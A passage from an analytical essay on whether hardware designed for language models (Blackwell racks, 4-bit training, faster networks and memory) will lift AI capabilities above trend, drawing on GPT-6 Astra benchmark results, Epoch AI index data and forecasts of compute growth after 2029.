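Lockwood also had data on a couple of dozen recent training runs, most of which seem to have lasted hours or days rather than months. He takes this to mean that companies now use large clusters mainly to finish sooner. A job that takes a month on 10,000 accelerators takes about three days on 100,000, at roughly the same cost. But he doesn't say whose runs they were. Most training runs are small, so a sample this small could easily miss the handful that produce frontier models.

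If he is right, part of the planned redesign is unnecessary. He expects less need for very large networks and for co-packaged optics, which Nvidia's 1,152-accelerator system depends on. His argument also reveals a weakness in the forecast, because hardware first used for models in 2030 will be based on what its designers believed around 2026, just as Fairwater was based on what its designers believed in 2023.

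### GPT-6 Astra

The best reply to Lockwood came four months later with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says it trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site in its largest training run ever (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the hardware was Blackwell systems of 72 accelerators, according to PC Gamer. He also said that 400,000 GPUs would come online for the next model.

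OpenAI must have expected scale to help, because it used the building for one enormous run when it could have divided those accelerators among many smaller runs or used them to serve customers. Sunk costs can explain why a company finishes a building, but not why it then chooses to use it for a single run.

Astra also avoided GPT-4.5's commercial problem. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, the same as Anthropic charges for Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its overall index at about 40% of the cost per task, largely because Astra used a third as many output tokens. The newer racks may have made a large model affordable. Astra may also be smaller than people assume, since the number of accelerators used in training doesn't determine a model's size.

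It also doesn't determine the amount of training, which depends partly on how long the run lasted. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days and its cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is 100,000 GPUs multiplied by those durations and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Infobae gives no source for the duration, so this is weak evidence.

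Lockwood's strongest claim is that giant clusters are no longer essential. Astra is a counterexample only if it would have been a worse model without a giant cluster. We can use Astra's scores to check whether the new hardware produced an unusual improvement.

### Was Astra above trend?

Epoch AI gives Astra an ECI of 167, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate. A better test is to compare Astra with the line Epoch AI fitted to the best reasoning models released up to June 2026. Epoch AI also calculated a 90% range for the next model's score.

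The next table compares Astra with this line. It includes Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and two earlier OpenAI models trained on Blackwell.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
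| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | +1.7 |

Astra is 1.7 points above the line and well inside the range of 162.0 to 170.8. The other three models helped determine the line, so they are bound to be fairly close to it, but they show no jump either. Nvidia's move from 8 linked accelerators to 72 was the largest increase in its scale-up systems so far, and the ECI trend does not visibly change when models trained on the new racks appear.

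The test could have missed a moderate effect. Doubling effective compute beyond the usual trend should add 4 or 5 points, which would have put Astra at about 170, still inside the range. A fourfold gain should add 9 points, which would have put it at 174, clearly outside. The result is evidence against a fourfold gain from Blackwell racks but is compatible with a twofold one. The best score in late November 2026, 173, was more than 4 points above the extended line but still inside the range for its date.

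Without faster chips and larger clusters, Astra would probably have fallen below the trend, which already includes yearly improvements in both.

Before Astra, OpenAI trained another flagship, GPT-5.5, at the Texas site on the first generation of Blackwell racks, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. The score rose by 5.3 points from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Astra in September, close to the 5.2 that the trend predicted. OpenAI used the same family of racks for both, so the improvement came from using more of them or from better methods.

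### Why did some scores jump?

Individual benchmarks show larger gains than the index. The table shows some of the scores from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released two months earlier.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploiting recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
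| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing tasks | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The ARC-AGI-3 result overstates the jump because OpenAI ran Astra with its own set-up, which changes two settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard set-up, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

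If extra pretraining had caused these jumps, scores would probably have risen more evenly across benchmarks. BrowseComp had little room left to improve, but LifeSciBench and DeepSWE had plenty and barely moved. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which fits the uneven pattern better. More hardware could still have helped indirectly by providing enough compute for that training.

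Astra's successor provides another reason for caution, because it gained almost as much on one test as the step up to OpenAI's largest training run. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Astra scored 5.7 points more than Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks later, added another 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The price per token fell by only a fifth, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also says the new models need fewer output tokens.

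### What is known about Claude Mythos?

Anthropic's Mythos models are harder to interpret. The model behind Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored only half a point above trend. It was still a large step within Anthropic's own range, since Claude Opus 4.8 had scored nearly 5 points less twelve days earlier. But Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 six weeks after Fable 5, and the difference between their scores is well within the uncertainty.

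The hardware used to train Mythos 5 can only be inferred. Amazon's Rainier site began operating eight months before the model's release, so Anthropic could have trained it there, but Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and could have used either or both. If most of the training took place at Rainier, then Amazon's chips and Nvidia's Blackwell racks led to models at about the same distance from the trend, which would suggest that the particular hardware design matters less than the amount of computing. Unless it is known where Anthropic trained Mythos 5, the model isn't evidence for or against that conclusion.

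### What else changed?

Some of Astra's improvement may have come from its architecture. Latent Space, a newsletter whose writers had early access to Astra, calls it "lightly looped". In a looped model, data passes through some layers more than once, so each token gets more arithmetic without extra parameters. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped, and Brockman declined to discuss the architecture. If it is, some of the gain came from a design change that would also work on older accelerators.

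The effects of reinforcement learning and pretraining are just as hard to separate. OpenAI credits Astra to research in both and in alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Brockman told Stratechery that a great deal of the computing went into safety and alignment. Some of those 100,000 GPUs may therefore have done little to raise the scores. If so, the size of the run overstates how much computing went into improving Astra's capabilities.

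Research effort also grows alongside the hardware. OpenAI says Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. Better models help researchers produce the next ones, and would do so even if chips stopped improving. Epoch's index can't separate the effects of any of these causes from those of better accelerators.

### How could one isolate the hardware?

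A developer could settle much of this by testing hardware the way Gundlach and colleagues tested the parts of a transformer. It would train the same model on the same data using an old system and a new one, with the same budget for each, and measure how far each run gets. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the advantage grows with scale. The models would have to be large, because a model that fits comfortably in one server gains nothing from a rack of 72 accelerators. The experiment would therefore be expensive, and no developer seems to have published one.

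Companies could help outsiders much more cheaply by publishing the type of accelerator, the total accelerator-hours, the utilisation, and the shares of computing used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. For Astra, OpenAI has given only the location and a minimum number of GPUs, while Huang has named the type of system.

Without such figures, the closest we can get to an experiment is comparing companies that received new hardware with companies that did not. American export rules have barred sales of Blackwell accelerators to Chinese developers. If Blackwell gave its users a large advantage, Chinese models should have fallen further behind after the first models trained on Blackwell appeared in early 2026.

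Epoch AI's data allow a rough version of this test with Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Its best model was 7.5 points below the trend in November 2025, 9.0 points below in April 2026 and 6.1 points below in July 2026. The gap did not widen steadily or reach 15 points, even though Moonshot also had less money and fewer chips.

This comparison has serious weaknesses. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems abroad, and they can learn from American models. Moonshot may also have improved its methods faster than its rivals, which would hide a real effect of hardware. Each score is uncertain by two or three points in either direction. Like the trend test, the comparison is evidence against a large jump from Blackwell, but it is weaker evidence.

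OpenAI's next model may offer a cleaner comparison. Infobae calculates that 400,000 GPUs in Blackwell racks would need about 1.2 gigawatts, which matches the full planned capacity of the Texas site. If OpenAI trains the model there, it will have four times as many accelerators of much the same design. The model's score would then give some idea of how much adding accelerators helps without a new design, and could serve as a baseline for later models trained on Rubin or Kyber.

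## How much can hardware designed for language models still gain?

Redesigned hardware would have to multiply effective compute about tenfold beyond the usual trend to bring a large gain, defined here as 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Larger linked memory would provide a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five would have to come from computing with fewer bits, keeping accelerators busier, or making the chips faster.

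### Fewer bits per number

Circuits that multiply short numbers are smaller and use less energy than circuits that multiply long numbers, so more of them fit on a chip. Short numbers also take up less memory and cross the network faster. Developers previously trained language models mostly with 16-bit numbers. Training in 8 bits is now common, and Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators also support 4-bit formats.

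In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of about 4.5 bits.

According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, Blackwell is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. With 4-bit numbers it is four times as fast in the first version (GB200) and six times as fast in the second (GB300). These are peak speeds. Some layers don't tolerate 4 bits, and training fails if every layer uses them. Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in a more precise format. If those layers use 8 bits, the gain over training entirely in 8 bits is at most:

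- GB200: 1 / (0.85/2 + 0.15) = 1.7
- GB300: 1 / (0.85/3 + 0.15) = 2.3

The real gain is smaller because attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, also stays in a more precise format, and the methods that keep 4-bit training stable take extra computing time. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2025) compared thousands of combinations of these methods to find those that help most for the computing time they take.

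### Does 4-bit training make worse models?

Nvidia's tests of 4-bit training are encouraging. A 12-billion-parameter model trained in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model did about 3 points worse on coding, which Nvidia suspects is noise. Nvidia then used 4-bit pretraining for the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Training the larger model, which has 55 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens took about 6.6×10^24 FLOP. Nesov's imagined model of 2028 would take 3,000 times as much.

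To estimate how much the 4-bit format raised Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss, Nvidia copied the model at three points in training and continued each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit copies. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared complete runs of a trillion tokens and found larger gaps. Even with its best method, the gap was nearly 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

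These small gaps matter because the reducible loss is small too. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, the best model for 6×10^25 FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.110. A gap of 0.4% adds 0.007 to the loss, and a developer would need about 1.55 times as much compute to remove it, which uses up most of a 1.7-fold speed-up. At 2×10^28 FLOP, the reducible loss is 0.045, and removing the same gap would take three times as much compute, which is more than 4-bit training saves.

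This calculation may be too pessimistic. It depends on the uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss, and 4-bit training lowered Nvidia's test scores less than the loss suggests. Developers can also use 4 bits selectively. Nvidia found that switching to 16 bits for the last phase of training narrows the gap, and it thinks 8 bits might work as well. If the last fifth of training used 8 bits, the gain on GB300 would fall from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.8.

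Another option is to use 4 bits for only part of each training step. In the forward pass the model makes its predictions, and in the backward pass the software works out how to adjust the parameters. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, tested 4 bits in each pass separately on a model with 430 million parameters. Using 4 bits only in the backward pass raised the loss by as little as 0.32%, while using them only in the forward pass raised it by at least 0.94%. The backward pass accounts for about two thirds of the arithmetic, so training on GB200 with 4 bits in the backward pass and 8 in the forward pass could be up to 1.5 times as fast as training in 8 bits alone.

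### Will the largest runs use fewer bits or more?

Earlier scaling laws treat rounding as if it made the model smaller or gave it less data. A developer can then make up for the damage with a somewhat larger model and still save compute, because lower-precision arithmetic needs less of it. On this view, 4-bit training looks attractive. *Quartet* (2025) calculates that 4 bits might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the most compute-efficient precision between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets.

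Kim and colleagues add two terms to the law:

L = (A/(r·N)^a + B/(q·D)^b)^g + e₁ + e₂ + E

Here r and q reduce the effective numbers of parameters (N) and tokens (D), and g is a fitted exponent. The new terms, e₁ and e₂, are errors from the forward and backward passes, and they remain however large the model or dataset is.

An example from the same work shows how an error can persist. Suppose the best value for a parameter is 0.25, but the format allows only whole numbers. The training software stores a precise value but calculates each adjustment from the rounded one. When the rounded value is 0, the software raises the precise value. Once the precise value passes 0.5, it rounds to 1, and the software lowers it again. The rounded value therefore keeps returning to 1, which is worse than 0, however long training continues.

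If such errors matter, a fixed penalty takes more compute to offset as the reducible loss shrinks. Kim and colleagues therefore predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget, so the largest runs should use 4 bits for less of their work. Their law predicted losses better than earlier ones, but their models had at most 0.9 billion parameters and trained on at most 36 billion tokens. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a simpler training method, concludes instead that low precision need not put a floor under the loss if developers scale up model size and training length appropriately.

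Small experiments are a poor guide to whether 4-bit training works, because problems can appear late. Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits, and training went wrong only after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of their methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion. Nemotron 3 Ultra is better evidence that 4-bit training works over long runs, because its gap stayed between 0.25% and 0.28% from 5 to 16 trillion tokens. But either a persistent error or a smaller effective model could produce a steady gap, so this result doesn't settle the dispute.

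Training with fewer than 4 bits would probably not help. *QuEST* (2025) tested training with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits and found 4 close to the best choice. Moving to 4 bits doesn't require hardware from after 2029, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support it.

### Keeping accelerators busy

A training run at 40% utilisation could become at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Waiting for data and for other accelerators will always take some time, so a more realistic target is 70%, which would make the run 1.75 times as fast.

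The best public speed tests are in MLPerf Training, a set of standard tasks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sets the rules and publishes the results, but the companies run the tests themselves. Nvidia reports that its systems had the fastest result on every task in version 6.0, published in June 2026, and that no other platform had results for both of the new mixture-of-experts tasks. On one of these tasks, based on DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 accelerators finished in two minutes. Such a short test gives little information about the failures and delays of a run that lasts months.

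Nvidia also claims that GB300 racks train significantly faster than GB200 racks. It attributes the gain to a larger power supply and to more memory, which lets developers divide the model among fewer accelerators. But its comparison mixes entries from version 6.0 and the previous version, so newer software may account for some of the difference. Nvidia reports that software alone made GB300 about 1.3 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3 in three months, raising its speed from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per accelerator.

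In a separate post, Nvidia compares the figure of 1,648 with an earlier GB200 result of 606 and calls this a threefold gain in one generation, though the ratio is 2.7. Nvidia also says in that post that software made GB300 1.5 times as fast in six months. That leaves a factor of at most 1.8 for the hardware, and probably less, because the GB200 result also used older software. These are all Nvidia's own claims.

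A GB300 accelerator has an 8-bit peak of about 5,000 trillion FLOP per second. The 1,648 trillion achieved is only about a third of that, even after months of tuning by Nvidia, which makes the chip. Nvidia's engineers had already made nearly all the communication between the model's experts run at the same time as other work, so faster networks alone may not close most of the gap.

### What could better networks add?

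*Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how system design affects training speed. The team, from Intel and Georgia Tech, simulated training three models on clusters of up to 65,536 accelerators. The models were GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters; one resembling the rumoured design of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts; and one with 29 trillion parameters and 128 experts. For each system, the software tried thousands of ways to divide the work and kept the fastest. In a check on 64 H100s, its predictions were within 10% of the measured speed.

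The table shows the systems compared. In the last one, FullFlat, optical links make the scale-out network as fast as the scale-up network.

| Per accelerator | Groups of 8 (H100 type) | Groups of 64 or 128 | FullFlat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (10^15 FLOP per second) | 2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 432 | 432 |
| Scale-up network (gigabytes per second) | 450 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
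| Scale-out network (gigabytes per second) | 50 | 200 | 1,600 |

In the most striking result, the newer systems train the 1.8-trillion-parameter model 50 to 70 times as fast as the H100-type system, with about 4,000 accelerators in each. This can't be the gain over a well-run H100 cluster. The new accelerators are only 4.6 times as fast at arithmetic, so utilisation would have to improve by a factor of 11 or more to explain the rest. Even if the new system reached 100% utilisation, the old one would have to be running at 9% or less, and real clusters reach several times that. Raising utilisation from 40% to 70%, combined with the faster chips, would make training eight times as fast.

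The comparison between the two newer systems is more useful because it holds the chips constant. FullFlat was about 30% faster than groups of 64 in the largest clusters, and Tithi and colleagues estimate its overall advantage over ordinary networks at 30–60%. They expect it to raise utilisation to 70% or more.

They also varied one component at a time. The next table gives the resulting speed-ups for the two mixture-of-experts models.

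| Change | 1.8 trillion parameters | 29 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times the arithmetic speed | 1.4–1.7 | 1.6–1.9 |
| 16 times the memory speed | Up to 4.5 | Up to 3.2 |
| 8 times the scale-up bandwidth | Up to 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 times the scale-out bandwidth | Up to 1.4 | 1.4 |

All these improvements have diminishing returns. For the smaller model, doubling scale-up bandwidth made training up to 1.6 times as fast, but doubling it twice more raised this only to 2.6 times. Making the linked groups larger helps until one group can hold all the experts of a layer. After that, traffic on the slower network takes less than 1% of the time, and larger groups add almost nothing. With a scale-out network of 100 gigabytes per second, this point came at 64 accelerators per group for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one.

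Memory speed has the largest effect in the table, but much of that gain will arrive before 2029. The simulation varied memory speed from 3 to 48 terabytes per second, and a Rubin accelerator already reads about 21, according to Nesov's figures.

The simulation measures tokens processed per second, not the quality of the resulting model. It also leaves out breakdowns, and FullFlat doesn't exist yet.

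### The limit on very large runs

Faster networks may do more to raise the maximum size of a training run than to speed up an ordinary one. Accelerators pool their results after every batch of text. Beyond a certain batch size, extra text improves each step very little, so developers can't keep enlarging the batch. If they add accelerators without enlarging it, each one does less arithmetic between exchanges, and eventually the exchanges take most of the time.

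Nesov's hypothetical 2028 model would have little time for each training step. It would train on about 420 trillion tokens, counting repeats. With batches of about 34 million tokens, as in the Intel simulation, that takes 12.5 million steps. To finish in three months, each step must take 0.6 seconds. If the model has 120 layers, and data passes through them all forwards and then backwards, each layer has about 2.6 milliseconds per pass, including all communication between accelerators.

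Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that moving data would begin to seriously reduce utilisation in three-month runs of more than about 10^28 FLOP. Nesov expects pretraining to pass that point in 2028 and to reach 2.2×10^29 FLOP in 2031. Larger batches, models with fewer layers, or better networks would raise the limit. In the Intel simulation, the H100-type system was fastest with about 16,000 accelerators, and adding more slowed it down. With accelerators in groups of 64, adding more beyond that number did not slow training but gained little. On FullFlat, 128 times as many accelerators trained the smaller model 89 times as fast.

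Without this network improvement, companies might have to stop enlarging their training runs. But the usual trend already includes growth in run size, so a network that allows larger runs mostly prevents a slowdown. It adds to the trend only when it also makes runs of a given size faster.

### Faster chips and the energy they use

Chips are improving steadily, but more slowly than headlines suggest. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Patel says that data-centre chips have drawn at most about 1 watt per square millimetre for two decades. Nvidia's newest chips draw 1,400 watts, Rubin will draw about 2,000 and Rubin Ultra about 4,000, mainly because each contains more silicon. More silicon makes an accelerator faster but also raises its cost and power use.

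At a site with a fixed power supply, speed per watt determines how fast the hardware can run in total. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per watt in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate it would triple in the three and three quarter years between the first shipments of Blackwell and the planned launch of Feynman. Nesov also assumes a threefold gain between those two generations, so his forecast for Feynman includes no improvement in energy efficiency beyond this trend.

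The laws of physics allow further gains in energy efficiency. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3×10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7×10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, hundreds of millions of times as much. The practical limit is far closer to what the H100 uses, because each operation switches many transistors, and switching them reliably takes much more energy than the minimum for erasing a bit. Moving data between memory and processor also uses energy.

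Patel mentions two possible improvements. Some engineers are trying to run chips at more than 1 watt per square millimetre, which would reduce the silicon needed for a given speed but in some cases make the chips less energy-efficient. That would help if chip factories were the bottleneck, but not if electricity were. Others want to stack memory directly on the processor, which would greatly increase memory speed. He gives no figures for either.

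### Does co-design multiply the gains?

Patel makes the most optimistic case for hardware built around language models. He argues that twofold gains in each of the model, software and hardware produce a 100-fold gain when engineers design all three together, rather than the eightfold gain expected from multiplying them.

This is partly true, because tests of single components, like those in the Intel simulation, can understate what a balanced system achieves. Suppose a training step spends a third of its time on arithmetic, a third on memory and a third on the network. Doubling the speed of any one makes the step 1.2 times as fast, and multiplying three such gains gives 1.7. But doubling the speed of all three together makes the step twice as fast.

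However, this effect can't turn three doublings, a factor of 8, into a factor of 100. In the example, the total gain is still only a factor of two. The total can exceed the product of the full gains only if one improvement makes another possible, as when the extra memory in GB300 racks allowed a better arrangement of the model. In SemiAnalysis' test, this made the gain about 1.8 times what the specifications implied, while Patel's claim needs an extra factor of 12.5.

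His main measurement is a roughly 30-fold improvement from Hopper to Blackwell in running DeepSeek's models, taken from his company's public benchmark, InferenceX. The figure is for inference on the best-optimised set-up, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the chips and how much from new software. Frontier capabilities stayed close to their usual trend when models trained on Blackwell appeared, so even a gain of this size in inference need not produce a jump in capability.

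The figure of 100 also includes gains from better models, which Patel says have contributed more than either hardware or software. These gains count as algorithmic progress, which the usual trend already includes. He thinks the contributions of models, hardware and software are hard to separate because developers design each model for particular chips. For example, DeepSeek designed the experts in its V3 model for Hopper and those in V4 for Blackwell and Huawei's chips, and its models run badly on Google's TPUs.

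Fitting a chip closely to today's models is also risky, because the chip may suit the models of 2030 badly. Patel says that researchers at the leading companies don't know what model design they will use in a year, while engineers have to settle a chip's design years before developers train on it. He expects companies to keep buying general-purpose accelerators partly for this reason.

### Are these gains one-time?

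Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that much of the recent progress in AI hardware can't be repeated. Companies moved from general processors to GPUs, and from 64-bit numbers in scientific computing to 8-bit numbers in AI. Once chips are fully adapted to AI, he expects progress to slow to the pace of ordinary chip improvement, probably around the end of the decade. If he is right, the forecast would be wrong about the timing, because adaptation would stop adding to progress just when large gains are predicted.

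Nesov makes a similar argument about racks. He thinks Blackwell essentially fixed a flaw in earlier systems, which linked too few accelerators for the models of their time. The flaw became serious when models began to reason at length, because every long output needs a large cache in fast memory. He argues that racks of 72 are large enough for the models that developers can afford to train on them, so he doesn't expect much larger racks to improve efficiency as much. The Intel simulation partly supports him, because groups larger than 64 hardly helped the smaller model. But the 29-trillion-parameter model kept benefiting from larger groups, up to 512, so the flaw could return if models become too large for their racks.

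One reply is that steady progress in hardware has always consisted of one-time gains. Engineers can introduce a particular transistor design, way of stacking memory or number format only once, and the trend continued because they kept finding further improvements. On this view, the end of one source of progress doesn't imply a slowdown.

Some sources of improvement have more room left than others. Utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't have less than one bit, so those gains must end, and 4-bit training at 70% utilisation would already be close to the end. Memory speed and energy per operation are still far from any known limit, so engineers may well find new improvements there. But that possibility also weakens the forecast, because if the usual trend has always depended on gains like these, new ones may only keep it going.

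### How much is left?

The table multiplies the remaining gains, starting from 8-bit training on Blackwell at 40% utilisation. Faster networks and memory speed up training by raising utilisation, so the table includes them only under utilisation. It includes linked memory only for the sparser models it allows. The last row before the total covers specialised chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning. They would make that stage 1.6 times as fast if they quadrupled the speed of half its work.

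| Source of gain | Low case | High case | What the high case assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit training | 1.0 | 1.8 | 8 bits for 15% of layers and the last fifth of training, with no lasting damage |
| Utilisation | 1.1 | 1.75 | Utilisation rises from 40% to 70% |
| Linked memory | 1.0 | 2.0 | Sparsity rises from 8 to 30 |
| Chip speed beyond the usual trend | 1.0 | 1.0 | Feynman improves at the usual rate |
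| Specialised generation chips | 1.0 | 1.2 | Reinforcement learning takes half of all training time |
| Total | 1.1 | 7.6 | |

In the low case, rounding errors cancel the benefit of 4-bit training, and developers gain little from sparser models because data is scarce. The total gain is less than one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the high case, the gain is about 13 points, close to the threshold of 15. This estimate is generous because it applies the full 4-bit gain to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and attributes all the improvement in utilisation to hardware, although better software would supply some of it.

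If every layer used 4 bits and utilisation were 100%, the total gain would be about 18-fold, well above the tenfold gain required. But Nvidia's own experiments rule out using 4 bits in every layer with current methods, and no large system comes near full utilisation.

Some of the gain in the high case will also come too early to count in the forecast. If developers adopt 4-bit training before 2029, the remaining gain is a factor of about 4.2, or 9 points.

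Even the 13 points depend on the usual trend continuing without any help from these sources. Computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, or 7.6-fold over five years, which is as much as the whole high case. If chipmakers need 4-bit arithmetic, larger racks and better networks just to keep up that pace, these improvements will do little to lift models above the trend.

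## How fast will computing power grow after 2029?

Better chips have contributed only a small part of the recent growth in training compute. Most of it came from longer training runs and from companies spending more every year, and neither can keep multiplying forever. When they level off, hardware will account for a larger share of the remaining growth, even if chips improve no faster than before.

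### The case for a slowdown

Nesov made this argument in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 accelerators, and the Texas site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell accelerators in 2026. The newer system would be about 160 times as fast, which means speed grew by a factor of 3.55 a year.

For the second half of that period he could also split the growth by cause. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the Texas system would cost $22–28 billion:

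3.3 (growth per year, 2024–2026) ≈ 2.35 (more spending) × 1.4 (more speed per dollar)

At the same pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure borderline plausible. He thinks nobody will fund the second unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops growing, only the 1.4 remains. Training compute would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that rise at 1.4-fold a year would take

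ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050. He does not particularly expect this outcome. It is what he thinks would happen if AI neither earned enough to justify larger systems nor improved through some new method.

### Would it be that slow?

Several readers replied that the slowdown would be milder. One expects Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear, which would make data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov answers that even a 60% saving happens only once and shortens the 22 years by less than three. If the saving came soon, it would add to growth before 2029 and make the slowdown afterwards sharper. Google probably already has this cost advantage with its TPUs.

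Another reader estimates growth in training compute from chips instead of dollars, by multiplying the growth in three things: speed per square millimetre of chip, the total area of chips that factories make, and the share of those chips used in one training run. For the late 2020s, the reader put these at 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 times a year, or about 3.3 times in total, which agrees with Nesov. But the share can't grow past 100%. Production has also grown quickly because AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer, and could expand into the rest. Once these two sources of growth run out, the reader expects compute to grow about 1.56 times a year, with 1.3 from production and 1.2 from better hardware.

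Nesov reached nearly the same rate by looking at earlier investment booms. The largest telecoms projects around the year 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the largest cloud companies could spend three or four times as much in a year. If AI budgets grow that slowly after 2029, the second 2,000-fold rise would finish in about 2045 instead of 2050. But he expects a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

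The 1.4 figure may depend on companies spending ever more on semiconductor research. If so, chips would improve little while spending on them stayed flat, and Nesov accepts that this would deepen the slowdown. But semiconductor advances take many years, so he thinks research funded by the boom of 2022–2030 might still produce better chips in the 2030s. This is one of the better arguments for large hardware gains after 2029, though he adds that such an effect has not been an obvious cause of recent progress.

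Another commenter thinks that if compute growth slowed by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use very large systems and to run out of ideas to test on them. Much of the improvement in models released in 2030 could therefore come from data centres finished before 2029.

### What companies have spent since

In 2025 Nesov reasoned that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world would earn about $100 billion a year. AI companies have moved towards that figure faster than most people expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with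 $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Lenders have been willing to pay for computing power in advance. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, will cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Other lenders put up $15.2 billion for data centres to house Anthropic's computers. Broadcom and its partners describe the TPU deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. These deals are good evidence about the next two years, but weak evidence about 2030, because the lenders are betting on future revenue.

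Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet demand. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If it does, they will have to fund any further growth in spending with savings, loans or new shares.

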